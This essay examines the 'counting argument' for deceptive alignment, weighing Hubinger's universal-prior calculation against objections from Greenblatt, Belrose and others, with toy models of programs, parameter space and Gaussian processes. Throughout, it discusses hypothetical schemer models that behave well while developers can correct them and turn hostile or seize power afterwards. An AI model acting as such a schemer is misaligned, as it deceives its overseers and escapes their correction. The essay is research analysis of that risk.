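Hubinger thinks the error is in step 2. There is only one line, but a huge number of programs draw it, including the simplest such program followed by any amount of irrelevant code. He thinks the inference in step 4 is valid once the count includes all of these programs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the line takes 50 bits and the lookup table takes 500, with the bits after the table free to specify any behaviour away from the data. Among strings of 1,000 bits, 2⁹⁵⁰ begin with the line program and 2⁵⁰⁰ begin with the table. The strings that begin with the line program therefore outnumber those that begin with the table by a factor of 2⁴⁵⁰, a number with 136 digits. The freedom in step 3 doesn't change this ratio, because the 2⁵⁰⁰ strings already include every possible behaviour away from the data.

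The addition task from the 2024 critique gives the same result. Storing one of the 19,999 possible sums takes log₂ 19,999, or about 14.3 bits. A table of 992 answers therefore needs around 14,200 bits, not counting those needed to identify the problems. If the rule for adding takes 500 bits, its weight is about 2^13,700 times the table's. Weighting programs by length thus predicts that a learner will generalise on this task, where counting functions predicted severe overfitting.

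The universal prior is less reliable about how much data a network needs. With the same 500-bit rule, the table becomes longer than the rule after 35 examples, but the networks that Caballero and colleagues trained only began to improve steeply at around 415 examples. The comparison is rough, because a longer rule would narrow the gap, but it gives no reason to treat the universal prior as an accurate description of those networks.

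When a commenter asked why larger networks generalise better, Hubinger answered that they can run algorithms that need more computation, so speed matters less and simplicity matters more in determining which algorithm training finds. He added that anyone who really believes in Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, must think that a learner generalises well exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior, and therefore that larger networks approximate one better. In this second argument, he infers the simplicity bias from the generalisation it is supposed to explain, so only the first offers a mechanism.

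Programs that behave well in training and differently elsewhere still get some weight. For example, a program might add correctly unless both numbers end in 777, a case that never comes up in training. If that exception takes 40 bits to write, all the programs that contain it together get 2⁻⁴⁰ of the weight of plain addition, however many different things they do when it applies. A schemer would not need extra bits for such an exception, because one goal, combined with an understanding of training, would lead it to behave well while its developers can correct it and badly afterwards.

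### Hubinger's sum over deceptive objectives

To apply the corrected count to scheming, Hubinger divides a model's program into three parts: a world model, which holds what the model knows; a search procedure, which finds actions that serve an objective; and the objective itself. He says the division isn't very realistic but is enough to show how the count works.

1. Schemers and aligned models need the same world model and the same search procedure. The bits for these cancel, and only the objectives differ.
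2. The simplest aligned objective takes *a* bits.
3. It takes *c* bits to specify that an objective is long-term. Singling out one particular long-term objective takes *b* more bits, so its full length is *c* + *b*.
4. Assume that *a* is less than *c* + *b*, so the simplest aligned objective is simpler than the simplest deceptive one. Assume also that *c* is less than *a*.
5. Any way of filling in the last *b* bits gives a deceptive objective. There are 2^*b* of them with a weight of 2^−(*c*+*b*) each, and their total weight is 2^−*c*.
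6. The odds of a schemer against an aligned model are therefore 2^−*c* to 2^−*a*, or 2^(*a*−*c*) to 1.

Greenblatt found the introduction of *b* confusing and posted a reworded version of that passage, which Hubinger accepted as equivalent to his own.

The first assumption in step 4 is a concession. Hubinger believes the simplest deceptive objective is probably simpler than the simplest aligned one, and he would normally argue for that directly, in what he calls a simplicity argument. Here he grants that the simplest aligned objective is simpler than any single deceptive one, to show that schemers can still be more likely in total because there are more of them.

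Suppose, for illustration, that the aligned objective takes 20 bits and each deceptive objective takes 25. The aligned objective then has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of any one deceptive objective. If 15 of the 25 bits specify "long-term" and the other 10 are free, there are 1,024 deceptive objectives, so the total weight favours schemers by 32 to 1. Comparing only the simplest objective on each side would favour the aligned model by the same margin.

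In both this argument and the parody, a class of programs has many free bits, but these cancel out and the fixed bits decide the result. A memorising program must fix about 14 more bits for each addition problem in its training data, whereas a schemer fixes no extra bits for each example, because it works out the right answers from its knowledge of the world and its wish to stay in use. Hubinger says the absence of overfitting is the whole reason to expect deceptive alignment, since deception is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data. He would worry much less about networks that overfitted, though they would also be less capable.

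Training data can therefore never change the odds in step 6, because schemers and aligned models both give the right answers and the learner discards neither. This makes the conclusion about scheming depend much more on the choice of universal computer than the conclusion about addition does. Switching to a different one might shift the description lengths by a few hundred bits. In the addition task, enough further examples will outweigh any such shift, because each one lengthens the table but not the rule. But if the gap between *a* and *c* is five bits, no amount of further data will make it outweigh the shift. One reasonable programming language could make schemers more likely and another could make aligned models more likely, even though we would expect networks to learn to add under both.

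A critic could also reject step 1, because scheming requires foresight and planning, which an honest model might not need. Steven Byrnes, who defended the counting argument in a later exchange, agreed that counting is evidence against a network having these abilities, and noted that a network with random weights certainly lacks them. But he replied that the argument concerns powerful AI that already has them, so their improbability no longer matters. His reply covers the general ability to plan, but not anything that only a schemer needs, such as a way to connect its own goal to what its trainers reward. If those extra parts take *d* bits, the odds fall to 2^(*a*−*c*−*d*) to 1.

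### Greenblatt's objection

Greenblatt replied that Hubinger had implicitly assumed that only one objective performs well enough in training without being a long-term goal. He thought this could be roughly right but not obviously so. A model's world model might represent many things that almost always accompany reward, and a model that pursued any of them would try as hard to get reward as a schemer would. Such a model might not be strictly aligned, since its objective could diverge from the developers' wishes in new situations. It might still be safe in practice, for example if its objective concerned only the near future.

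The illustration above shows how much depends on this. The deceptive objectives still take 25 bits each, and every non-deceptive objective takes 20:

| Non-deceptive objectives | Deceptive objectives needed to break even | Odds of a schemer if there are 1,024 deceptive objectives | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 16 | 512 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

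With 16 non-deceptive objectives instead of one, the break-even point rises from 32 to 512. Sixteen objectives of 20 bits have the same total weight as one of 16 bits, which reduces the effective gap between *a* and *c* from five bits to one. Greenblatt himself pointed out that having several objectives changes the weight only by a constant factor, and that the same applies to deceptive objectives. A factor of 16 would make no difference if *a* exceeded *c* by a hundred bits, but here it removes most of the schemers' advantage.

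Hubinger agreed, replying, "Yep, that's exactly right." He said he had chosen the simplest possible formalisation, and that richer assumptions soon make the mathematics hard to manage. He had mainly wanted to show that the counting argument is sound and agrees with how machine learning is known to generalise. He still thinks concrete models are worth having even if they are wrong, because people easily confuse themselves without them.

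The concession changes how *a* has to be defined. Hubinger summed over every deceptive objective but compared the total with one aligned objective. For a fair comparison, *a* should be log₂(1/*W*), where *W* is the total weight of all the objectives that do well in training without being long-term goals. The corresponding figure for schemers is *c*. With these definitions, the members of each class can have different lengths and don't need to share an opening string of bits.

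Schemers could still be favoured under this definition. Suppose that "short-term goal" also takes 15 bits and leaves 10 free, so there are 1,024 short-term objectives of 25 bits each. Unlike a schemer's goals, most short-term goals give a model no reason to perform well. A model whose only goal concerns the number of commas in its next answer will get poor rewards, and training will discard it. If one short-term objective in 32 correlates closely enough with reward to survive, 32 of them remain, with a total weight of 2⁻²⁰. The odds are again 32 to 1 in favour of schemers. Greenblatt's objection therefore depends on how many short-term goals would survive training, which depends on how closely the things a model can represent correlate with reward.

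### Counting and simplicity as one argument

Byrnes calls the counting argument and the simplicity argument "two sides of the same coin". In the counting argument, "The goal is helpfulness" is a single entry in a long list that also includes "The goal is aardvark", "The goal is abacus" and so on. The simplicity argument starts from the fact that "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "is", the computer takes whatever comes next in its memory as the goal. "Pick the goal at random" is therefore quite a simple specification, and a program that follows it is very unlikely to end up with the goal its developers intended.

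The equivalence is exact for a dictionary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) words. If all words have codes of equal length, choosing one takes 17 bits. Leaving the word open saves those 17 bits, which gives odds of 2¹⁷ to 1, matching the number of words. In general, as Hubinger found, if *c* bits specify "any long-term goal" and *a* bits specify the intended goal, the odds are 2^(*a*−*c*) to 1.

This agreement holds only for a weighted count. Suppose the language has a three-bit abbreviation for "helpfulness", perhaps because the concept comes up often. Helpfulness then has one eighth of the total weight, and the other 131,071 words share the remaining seven eighths. There are as many alternatives as before, but the odds against helpfulness have dropped from 131,071:1 to 7:1. We can infer little about the odds from the number of possible goals unless we also know how long each description is.

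Byrnes also considered what would happen if a model received the simplest possible goal, which he suggested would be something like "blackness". Such a goal would obviously be badly misaligned. He thought he would explain why to a friend with an informal counting argument: there are so many goals that the simplest is very unlikely to be the one people want.

After reading Greenblatt's rewording, Turner suggested instead that Hubinger had "exclusively made a simplicity argument without any counting involved". On this reading, the argument combines a claim about which objectives have short descriptions with an empirical claim that SGD is more likely to produce networks with such objectives.

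Turner's suggestion seems to conflict with the illustration, where the simplest objective was aligned but the 1,024 deceptive ones together outweighed it. Under a universal prior, however, this can happen only within narrow limits. Suppose that the free part of a deceptive objective is 1,000 bits long. One way to fill it is with a thousand zeros, which a short instruction can replace. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the simplest deceptive objective is only *c* + 20 bits long, and the whole class outweighs it by a factor of about 2²⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Comparing the simplest objectives on each side then gives the same winner as adding up the class, unless *a* lies between *c* and *c* + 20.

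Turner is therefore nearly right about programs in a general-purpose language. The counting argument could be stronger if a model stored its objective in a fixed format, such as a list of numbers of set length, because every objective would then take up the same space.

The dispute is partly about the term "counting argument". In a related exchange, one participant complained that the term is confusing if it covers every correct argument about probability. Another replied that anyone working out likelihoods in a finite space has to count cases and weight each by its relative probability, but wasn't fond of the term either. Whatever the argument is called, its conclusion depends on *a* and *c*, and Hubinger's comment doesn't argue for either value. He acknowledges that a reader could reject the assumption that *c* is smaller.

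### From programs to networks

A neural network isn't a string of code, so the argument needs a link between description length and training. Carlsmith examines this link in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. He calls Hubinger's measure "re-writing simplicity", because it measures how long the program would be if a large, messy network were rewritten in a language like Python. He notes that this is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity. He complains that discussions of the subject are often vague about which kind of simplicity they mean and in what sense SGD selects for it.

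Belrose sees no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a universal computer, to carry over to neural networks, and she thinks deep learning does not approximate the universal prior in any meaningful sense. If she had to assume that prior, she might agree that it could lead to scheming, but she would treat this as a reason not to model machine learning with it, and she considers an obviously incorrect formalism much worse than none.

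In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger defended a more modest position than his original comment suggests. Turner had complained that neither he nor the dozens of people he had discussed the subject with knew this argument about strings of bits, and that Hubinger never mentioned Turing machines in his 2022 talk. Hubinger answered that the universal prior is not his real reason for expecting deceptive alignment, and that he had used it to show an error in the essay. He compared the formalism to a proof-checker, which can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true.

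Turner thought that the symbols mostly made informal intuitions look formal, such as the idea that a network divides neatly into a world model, a search procedure and an objective. He feared that the symbols made the argument harder to criticise. When Hubinger invited critics to offer a mathematical model with a different result, Turner called this a strange burden of proof, since people can point out a model's flaws without having a better one.

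The formalism does expose an error in the count of functions, which is that weighting them equally makes false predictions. Hubinger overstates the error when he says that the count yields no well-defined mathematical object. Turner replied that the set of functions that label all the training data correctly is well defined, and the addition task supports him, because its tables are finite in number and anyone can give them equal weight. The universal prior avoids the false predictions, but so would any other prior that favours a short rule over a long table, including one that disfavours schemers.

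One way to build such a prior is to account for running time. The universal prior depends only on a program's length, so two programs of equal length get the same weight even if one finishes at once and the other runs for a million years. A network, however, has to produce each output with limited computation. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the false story it tells, and he agrees that this is some evidence against scheming, though perhaps a tiny amount.

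Hubinger says he usually prefers a prior that limits total computation. He mentions a speed prior, which penalises long running times, and a circuit prior, which favours algorithms that need only a small logic circuit. He suspects most adjustments of this kind leave his conclusion unchanged. Whether they do depends on how large the penalty is compared with the gap between *a* and *c*. In the illustration with one aligned objective, a five-bit penalty would bring the odds back to even.

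## How does it run when the weight comes from the network's parameters?

When the argument counts programs, the odds of a schemer depend on the choice of programming language. There is less to choose with a real network, because its developers settle its design and draw its starting weights from a known probability distribution, the *initialisation distribution*. This distribution can serve as the measure μ, and Greenblatt's charitable reading of Hubinger's talk relies on it.

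### Drawing networks at random

The argument imagines the following procedure:

1. Draw a complete set of weights from the initialisation distribution.
2. Run the network on the training data without training it. Keep it if it gets everything right, and otherwise throw it away.
3. Repeat until there is a large collection of networks that passed.
4. Find the share of the collection that are schemers.

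Nobody could do this with a large network. On the addition task from the 2024 critique, a network that guessed at random would pass about once in 10^4,267 draws. The procedure is only a way to define a probability:

P(schemer | fits *D*) = P(schemer and fits *D*) / P(fits *D*),

where *D* is the training data and both probabilities on the right refer to a single draw. In reinforcement learning, "fits *D*" means "gets high reward". To conclude anything about training, a proponent must also assume that gradient descent arrives at each kind of network about as often as this procedure does, which researchers have tested on small networks.

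Belrose agreed that the initialisation distribution is the right measure for an argument about parameters. But she would not call the result a counting argument, because it uses the distribution that developers draw from rather than treating all settings as equally likely.

The draw is over weights, but the parameter-function map turns it into a preference among functions. Take a network with three weights that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs *abx* + *cy*. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose that *x* and *y* are always equal in training, much as colour and shape always varied together in the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, and that the correct output is that same number. Seven of the 27 settings fit:

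| Function | Settings that fit the data | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| output = *y* | *c* is 1, and *a* or *b* is 0 | 5 | 71% |
| output = *x* | *c* is 0, and *a* and *b* are both 1 or both −1 | 2 | 29% |

Counting functions would give each rule 50%. The data do not favour *y*, so the preference for *y* comes entirely from the network, which multiplies *y* by one weight and *x* by two weights. The share for *y* also depends on the initialisation distribution. It rises to 86% if each weight has an 80% chance of starting at 0, a 10% chance of starting at 1 and a 10% chance of starting at −1.

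Redundancy creates a preference only if it is uneven. If each function had exactly five settings of the weights that computed it, drawing weights at random would be the same as drawing functions at random. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the redundancy is uneven in ReLU networks, a common type whose neurons pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. The "functional dimension" at a given setting is roughly the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. It is lower than the number of weights, and it varies across parameter space. For example, if a neuron's signal is negative for every input, small changes to the weights that feed it don't change the function.

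Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that this unevenness strongly favours simple functions. They conclude from theory and experiments with random networks that a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* attributes the bias to the way an untrained network constructs its function from random parts, which is very different from picking one at random from a list of all functions. The paper calls equal probability for every function "conceptually wrong" in this setting.

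If so, the overfitting parody fails against the parameter version much as it does against the program version, because networks that add correctly would take up far more of parameter space than networks that memorise.

The procedure adds up the probabilities of all the parameter settings that compute each function. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) points out that the most probable setting generally does not compute the most probable function. For example, a function computed by one setting with probability 3% is less likely than a function computed by forty settings with probability 0.1% each, which together make 4%. With continuous weights, any setting can be made the most probable one by describing the network in different coordinates. Stretching a region lowers the probability per unit of volume inside it but leaves the region's total probability unchanged.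 The paper also notes that standard training with a penalty on the weights corresponds to looking for the single most probable setting, which gives some reason to doubt that training and random drawing would favour the same functions.

### The Fernandez–Soares dialogue

Some proponents had moved away from counting functions before Belrose and Pope published their critique. In late 2023, Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a conversation about what sorts of minds machine learning is likely to produce. They asked whether a model trained without special effort would share human values, a broader question than whether it would scheme. Fernandez, who had been talking to Pope, now weighted each function by how much of parameter space computes it.

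Fernandez said he "used to think the chances of alignment by default" were about 2^−10,000 to 1. He would still defend such odds for a search over Python programs but was less sure about neural networks. As Soares understood the reasoning, human values need about 10,000 bits to describe, so a random program has a 1 in 2^10,000 chance of containing them.

Soares rejected this figure even as a naive estimate. In his view, the relevant number is how many bits it takes to specify human values *relative to the training data*. The conditional probability makes his point precisely. Write *b* for the number of bits, log₂(1/*P*). If every aligned network fits the data, then

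*b*(aligned | fits *D*) = *b*(aligned) − *b*(fits *D*).

Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to single out the aligned networks from all possible draws, and 9,900 bits to single out the networks that fit the data. That leaves 100 bits, so a network that fits the data has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being aligned.

Soares thought the remainder would take at least 100 bits. He imagined at least 33 "knobs" with about ten settings each, and all of the knobs have to be set correctly before an AI does anything valuable with the future. That gives 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110.

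One reader found the numbers absurd and argued that anyone whose estimate had moved by thousands of orders of magnitude should distrust the method that produced the first figure. Soares replied that the numbers were never betting odds. He thought the chance that he was wrong about SGD's biases was above 2^−100, as was the chance that some of the knobs are correlated. He also thought that any deliberate attempt at alignment would change the situation completely. He had wanted to find out where he and Fernandez disagreed about how programs weighted by length differ from "the number of ways that a model can be (weighted by SGD-accessibility)".

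Correlation between the knobs could be enough to invalidate the estimate. If a network acquires one human-like concept that sets 30 of the 33 knobs together, only four independent choices remain, and the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 10,000. As another reader suggested, training on human language may create such correlations, because it pushes a model towards human concepts.

At one point in the dialogue, the distribution over models is "so wide that a counting argument still more-or-less works". A reader replied with the overfitting parody, arguing that the same reasoning would have ruled out GPT-3 because more tricks score well in training than produce useful results. Weighting functions by how much parameter space they occupy answers the parody only if the weights favour useful behaviour, and a proponent of the counting argument then has to explain why they would not also favour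 good values.

Soares doubted that the basic argument could be made formal, since it amounts to "there's really a lot of ways for a model to do well in training". One commenter instead proposed training many different models to test whether they generalise alike. For scheming, this test would work only if it included situations in which a schemer would stop behaving well.

### Greenblatt's argument from long-range predictions

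Greenblatt offered a more specific reason to expect schemers to take up more of the space. To do well in a complicated environment, a network must predict many things, many of them about the distant future, but it needs only one quantity that tracks its reward almost perfectly. If the model's goal were a randomly chosen internal quantity, it would therefore be much more likely to concern long-run outcomes than to match reward.

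Greenblatt puts this in terms of *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal signals that researchers use to read off what the network represents. He argues that a random probe is far more likely to depend mostly on long-run outcomes than to correlate almost perfectly with reward.

Suppose a network computes ten independent quantities of equal variance. Six are long-range predictions, one predicts reward and three concern other things. A probe points in a random direction in the ten-dimensional space of these quantities.

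| What the random probe has to do | Probability |
|---|---|
| Get more than half its variance from the six long-range predictions | 69% |
| Get more than half its variance from the reward prediction | 1.5% |
| Have a correlation with reward above 0.99, positive or negative | 6 in a billion |

The comparison sets a loose standard for long-run goals and a strict one for reward. Greenblatt needs this difference, and he gets it from assumptions that he states openly:

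- The model has a goal slot, so that there is something for the random quantity to fill.
- The model's predictions take account of what the slot contains.
- Only a model that explicitly reasons about its training and tries to score well can perform well enough to be a plausible result.

Under the third assumption, a model with almost any long-run goal will work out that it should pursue reward, so a loose match is enough. A model that directly pursues a stand-in for reward loses reward wherever the two differ. Without this assumption, a randomly chosen long-run goal would usually produce bad behaviour, and training would remove it. Greenblatt accepts that a critic could reasonably contest all three assumptions.

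The result also depends on how the network stores its predictions. If five of the ten quantities were copies of the reward prediction, the chance of a near-perfect match would rise from 6 in a billion to about one in a thousand. If the network stored a single reward prediction at ten times the scale of everything else, the chance would be about 6%. The network could still compute the same function, because later weights could compensate for the larger scale. So a random probe is no more natural a choice than a random chord of a circle, unless something about training fixes the scale.

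Greenblatt partly anticipates this difficulty. He thinks critics can fairly argue that goals closely tied to reward have at least as much measure as all long-run goals combined. He also mentions "important caveats" about quantities a network has already learned from other data. A language model, for example, might represent approval and success in many forms before reinforcement learning begins.

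Another difficulty is that gradient descent does not fill a goal slot at random. While a model is too limited to understand its training, a goal that correlates with reward improves its score, but an unrelated long-run goal does not. Training therefore strengthens reward-correlated goals before the model can scheme. A random choice is more plausible if the goal forms late, after the model has learned to seek reward regardless of its goal. The conditional-sampling formula covers only finished networks, so it cannot distinguish goals that formed early from goals that formed late.

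### Are there more schemer settings?

In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger said he would be "very happy" to count over the parameter space of real networks if people understood it well enough.

Belrose took arguments about parameters more seriously than arguments about Turing machines, but she thought none of them worked. She said she could at least see why someone might think there are more schemers than saints when counting functions. But she called it "a substantive empirical claim that could easily turn out to be false" that more parameter settings correspond to scheming. She therefore thought that she and Pope had attacked the strongest version of the argument.

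She is right about the burden of proof. Having many possible goals does not guarantee that many parameter settings produce a schemer, because any extra machinery for scheming also constrains weights. Suppose that an honest model must keep each of *g* weights within a tenth of its range to have the right goal. A schemer can leave those weights free but must keep *m* other weights equally constrained to connect its goal to its training. The odds of a schemer are then 10^(*g*−*m*) to 1. The number of possible goals affects *g* but not *m*, and nobody knows either number for a model capable of scheming.

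This problem is easy to overlook, as an exchange after Hubinger's 2022 talk shows. When someone asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or literal parameters, he answered that the two do not correspond exactly, because a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that "it's pretty close". For this argument, the correspondence has to be very far from exact, since the bias towards simple functions exists only because some functions have vastly more parameter settings than others.

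The argument also depends on which parameter settings count as schemers. Belrose and Pope argue in a footnote that a goal cannot change without changing behaviour in some possible situation. If so, scheming is a property of the complete function, and we can add up the probabilities of the functions that scheme. Hubinger prefers to count algorithms, so one network could be a schemer and another not, even if they behave identically. Belrose suspected that he thinks there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network runs, where an algorithm is something like a logic circuit or Turing machine. She rejects that view. Their disagreement matters less for a schemer that would eventually act, because its complete function includes the betrayal.

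John Wentworth, another safety researcher, sketched an argument for the empirical claim. He starts from *singular learning theory*, which studies how the shape of parameter space affects what a network learns. As *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* explains, classical theory already accounts for good generalisation with unlimited data, so the puzzle is why networks generalise from small amounts. Singular learning theory attributes this to the parameter-function map, in which simpler functions take up more of parameter space because they leave more of the weights free to vary.

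Wentworth applies the same idea to general-purpose search, a single procedure that can solve many kinds of problems. It is more compact than a separate solution for each problem, so it should leave more weights free. He thinks this leads to a sound version of the counting argument.

Another commenter understood the argument as far as search but didn't see how it led from there to scheming. The argument does have this gap, because an honest model could use the same search procedure, and its share of parameter space would grow too. Belrose rejected the argument about search itself. She asked for a rigorous definition of "search" and suspected that networks are biased either against it or only towards harmless forms of it. Wentworth replied that a concept can lack a formal definition without being confused, since every science had to work without such definitions at first.

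### The Gaussian-process limit

Belrose named a case in which mathematicians can calculate the distribution over functions exactly, namely a network of infinite width. Take a network with one hidden layer of *n* neurons,

*f*(*x*) = [*v*₁*h*₁(*x*) + *v*₂*h*₂(*x*) + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ(*x*)] / √*n*,

where *hᵢ*(*x*) is the output of neuron *i* and *vᵢ* is the weight on that output. The weights are random, independent and centred on zero. For any single input, *f*(*x*) is then a sum of many independent terms of the same kind, and the central limit theorem implies that its distribution approaches a bell curve as *n* grows. The outputs for several inputs approach a joint bell curve in the same way. Mathematicians call a distribution over functions with this property a *Gaussian process*.

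The covariance *K*(*x*, *x*′) alone determines the whole distribution. It measures how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together across random draws of the weights. The network's design and initialisation distribution determine *K*. Similar results hold for deeper networks if every layer is very wide.

Conditioning on training data is then straightforward. Suppose the outputs for two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation *ρ*. Among the networks that output 1 for the first input, the output for the second has mean *ρ* and variance 1 − *ρ*². If *ρ* is zero, the training example carries no information about the other input, as in the equal-weight count of addition tables. The networks generalise from one input to the other when *ρ* is high.

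A very crude model of betrayal fits the same formula. Let the first input be an ordinary request and the second an opportunity to seize power, and let positive outputs be cooperative and negative ones hostile. If training has fixed the output for the ordinary request at 1, the chance of a hostile output for the other is:

| Correlation between the two inputs | Chance of a hostile output |
|---|---|
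| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 2% |
| 0.99 | about 1 in a trillion |

On this model, the danger depends on how similar the network's design makes the two situations. If only a subtle cue distinguishes them, the correlation will tend to be high and betrayal very unlikely. But useful models often have to respond to subtle cues, since adding the word "not" to a request can reverse the correct answer. Training on enough such examples would teach the network to separate inputs that are nearly the same under *K*.

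The calculation also counts every hostile output, including those caused by confusion. A schemer's hostile outputs would form a pattern, serving one goal across many situations. The Gaussian process assigns a probability to any such pattern, but someone first has to specify which patterns count as scheming.

Belrose suggested making the case more realistic with the *neural tangent kernel*, a formula for how a training step on one input changes the output for another. This replaces random drawing with a simulation of gradient descent. She also mentioned corrections for finite width. These matter because training barely changes what each hidden neuron computes in the usual form of the infinite-width limit, but the argument for scheming is about models that learn detailed internal representations of the world and of their own training.

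Hubinger called the proposal "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like", but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to high-level ones like deception. Belrose replied that he should then produce such an argument, since she had not seen one anywhere. Nobody appears to have published one since.

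## Do the restated arguments still rely on indifference?

Neither restatement gives every function equal probability, so the overfitting parody does not refute them, but they could still rely on the principle of indifference at a lower level. The version that draws network weights at random needs the principle least, because developers know the distribution they draw from. The version that weights programs by length starts from fair coin tosses, and Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about whether this amounts to assuming indifference.

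### Indifference over bits

Hubinger calls the equal chance of 0 and 1 at each step the indifference condition, and derives the preference for short programs from it. Belrose sees that preference as a strong assumption in its own right, and objects that equal probabilities for infinitely long strings can't add up to 1. She attributes the exponentially greater weight on shorter programs to the requirement that programs finish running, but acknowledges that the dispute might be about words.

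Each of them is right, one about infinite strings and the other about programs. A fair coin treats infinite strings alike, since all opening runs of *n* bits are equally likely. Programs, however, can all be written in one endless list. If every program had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if every program had probability zero, the total would be zero. The total must be 1, so any distribution over programs has to favour some of them.

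The finishing requirement is not where the preference for short programs comes from, though. Throwing out the programs that run forever and rescaling the rest leaves the ratio between any two survivors unchanged. The preference comes from the fair coin, together with the rule that the computer stops reading when a program is complete. The toy language with the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 shows how much the coin matters:

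| Program | All programs equally likely | All lengths equally likely | Fair bits | Each bit has an 80% chance of being 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 33% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 25% | 33% | 25% | 16% |
| 110 | 25% | 17% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 111 | 25% | 17% | 12.5% | 51% |

The first three columns apply indifference to programs, lengths and bits respectively. They give different results, as do the three methods of drawing a random chord. With the biased coin, one of the two longest programs gets more than half the weight. Hubinger's prior is therefore both a form of indifference, as he says, and a substantive assumption, as Belrose says.

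A weaker preference for simplicity can be justified without indifference. *Is simplicity truth indicative* points out that if someone lists infinitely many hypotheses in any order, their probabilities must eventually shrink along the list. More complicated hypotheses must come later on average, because there are only finitely many short descriptions. This argument constrains only the far end of the list. There are about 33 million strings of fewer than 25 bits, and a distribution can rank them in any order. If the goals of schemers and aligned models have descriptions of around that length, the argument doesn't determine which goals are more probable.

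### The choice of programming language

In Hubinger's calculation, the odds of a schemer are 2^(*a*−*c*) to 1, where *a* is the length of the simplest aligned objective and *c* is the length of "long-term goal". Changing the programming language can increase each length by up to *i* bits or reduce it by up to *j* bits, where *i* and *j* are the lengths of the interpreters needed to translate between the two languages in each direction. The gap between *a* and *c* can therefore change by up to *k* = *i* + *j* bits, and the odds by a factor of up to 2^*k*. That factor is about a million if *k* is 20 and about 10⁶⁰ if *k* is 200.

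A small change to the programming language can reverse the result. In the earlier illustration, *a* was 20 and *c* was 15, so schemers were favoured by 32 to 1. Suppose a new language adds one bit to the front of every program. If the bit is 0, the computer uses the aligned objective, and if it is 1, the computer runs whatever follows in the old language. Programmers can still express everything they could before, but the aligned objective now takes 1 bit and "long-term goal" takes 16, so the odds become 32,768 to 1 in favour of the aligned model.

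A proponent could fairly complain that this language is rigged, because the 20 bits have only moved from the program into the definition of the language. A commenter in a 2026 discussion argued more generally that someone can make a peculiar goal likely only by putting a lot of specific information about it into the weighting. He gave the example of an AI that wants to spend its time building anime catgirls, and said he would bet 999,999 to 1 against getting such an AI from a random value function weighted by length.

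The complaint is reasonable for a language invented from scratch. But a network trained on human writing already has internal shortcuts for many things people care about, probably including helpfulness, following instructions, deception and power. The assumption that neither goal has a shortcut is therefore a claim about networks, and it needs evidence.

Ordinary experiments could not supply that evidence. The rigged language adds one bit to every other program, so it ranks those programs in the same order as the old language did. It still gives a line a higher prior than a lookup table, and addition a higher prior than memorisation, by the same factors. The two languages therefore fit the results on such tasks equally well, but they lead to opposite conclusions about scheming. Hubinger would choose the computer whose prior is closest to how machine learning generalises, and these results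 could not settle which of the two that is.

The word "simple" causes a related problem. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* notes that low description length implies high probability if the language is efficient, meaning it gives likely hypotheses short descriptions. But "simple" then just means "likely", and we can't use intuitions about simplicity to work out which hypothesis is likely.

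In information theory, an efficient code gives an outcome with probability *p* about log₂(1/*p*) bits. If training produced aligned models 90% of the time and schemers 10% of the time, "aligned" would take about 0.15 bits and "schemer" about 3.3. Swapping the percentages would swap the lengths. Because these lengths are derived from the probabilities, using them to predict what training produces would be circular. Proponents need a measure of length they can apply before knowing what training produces, such as the number of weights a goal takes up, and evidence that training favours goals that are short by that measure.

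### Does a network run one particular algorithm?

During the argument with Hubinger, someone asked whether instrumental convergence fails for the same reason that counting functions does. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same strategies, such as gaining power. Hubinger thought instrumental convergence did provide meaningful evidence of danger, but that the count should cover algorithms instead of functions.

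Belrose was only 40–50% confident that she had understood his view. She denies that there is a definite fact about which algorithm a network runs, and she rejected the idea that anyone could count algorithms separately from both the network and its function.

In the two-weight network, whose output is *abx*, whether most algorithms ignore the input depends on how we tell algorithms apart. Five settings of the weights make the output zero. These can count as one algorithm if only the result matters, as three if it matters whether the signal is lost at the first weight, the second or both, and as five if every multiplication matters. Across the whole network, the algorithms that ignore the input are then 1 in 3, 3 in 7 or 5 in 9, so they are a majority only when every multiplication matters.

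Hubinger could avoid the problem by weighting functions with the universal prior. Each function would get the combined weight of all the programs that compute it, so he would not need to say which of those programs a network runs. But his sum has separate terms for a model's world model, search procedure and objective, and a function has no such parts. He would need another way to show that the functions schemers compute get more weight.

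Belrose's objection is weaker against the argument about parameters, because a network has definite weights. It may be unclear whether some networks count as schemers, but that only makes the probability of a schemer less precise. If 10% of the networks that fit the data were clearly schemers and another 20% were borderline, the probability would be between 10% and 30%.

### What does counting add once possibilities have weights?

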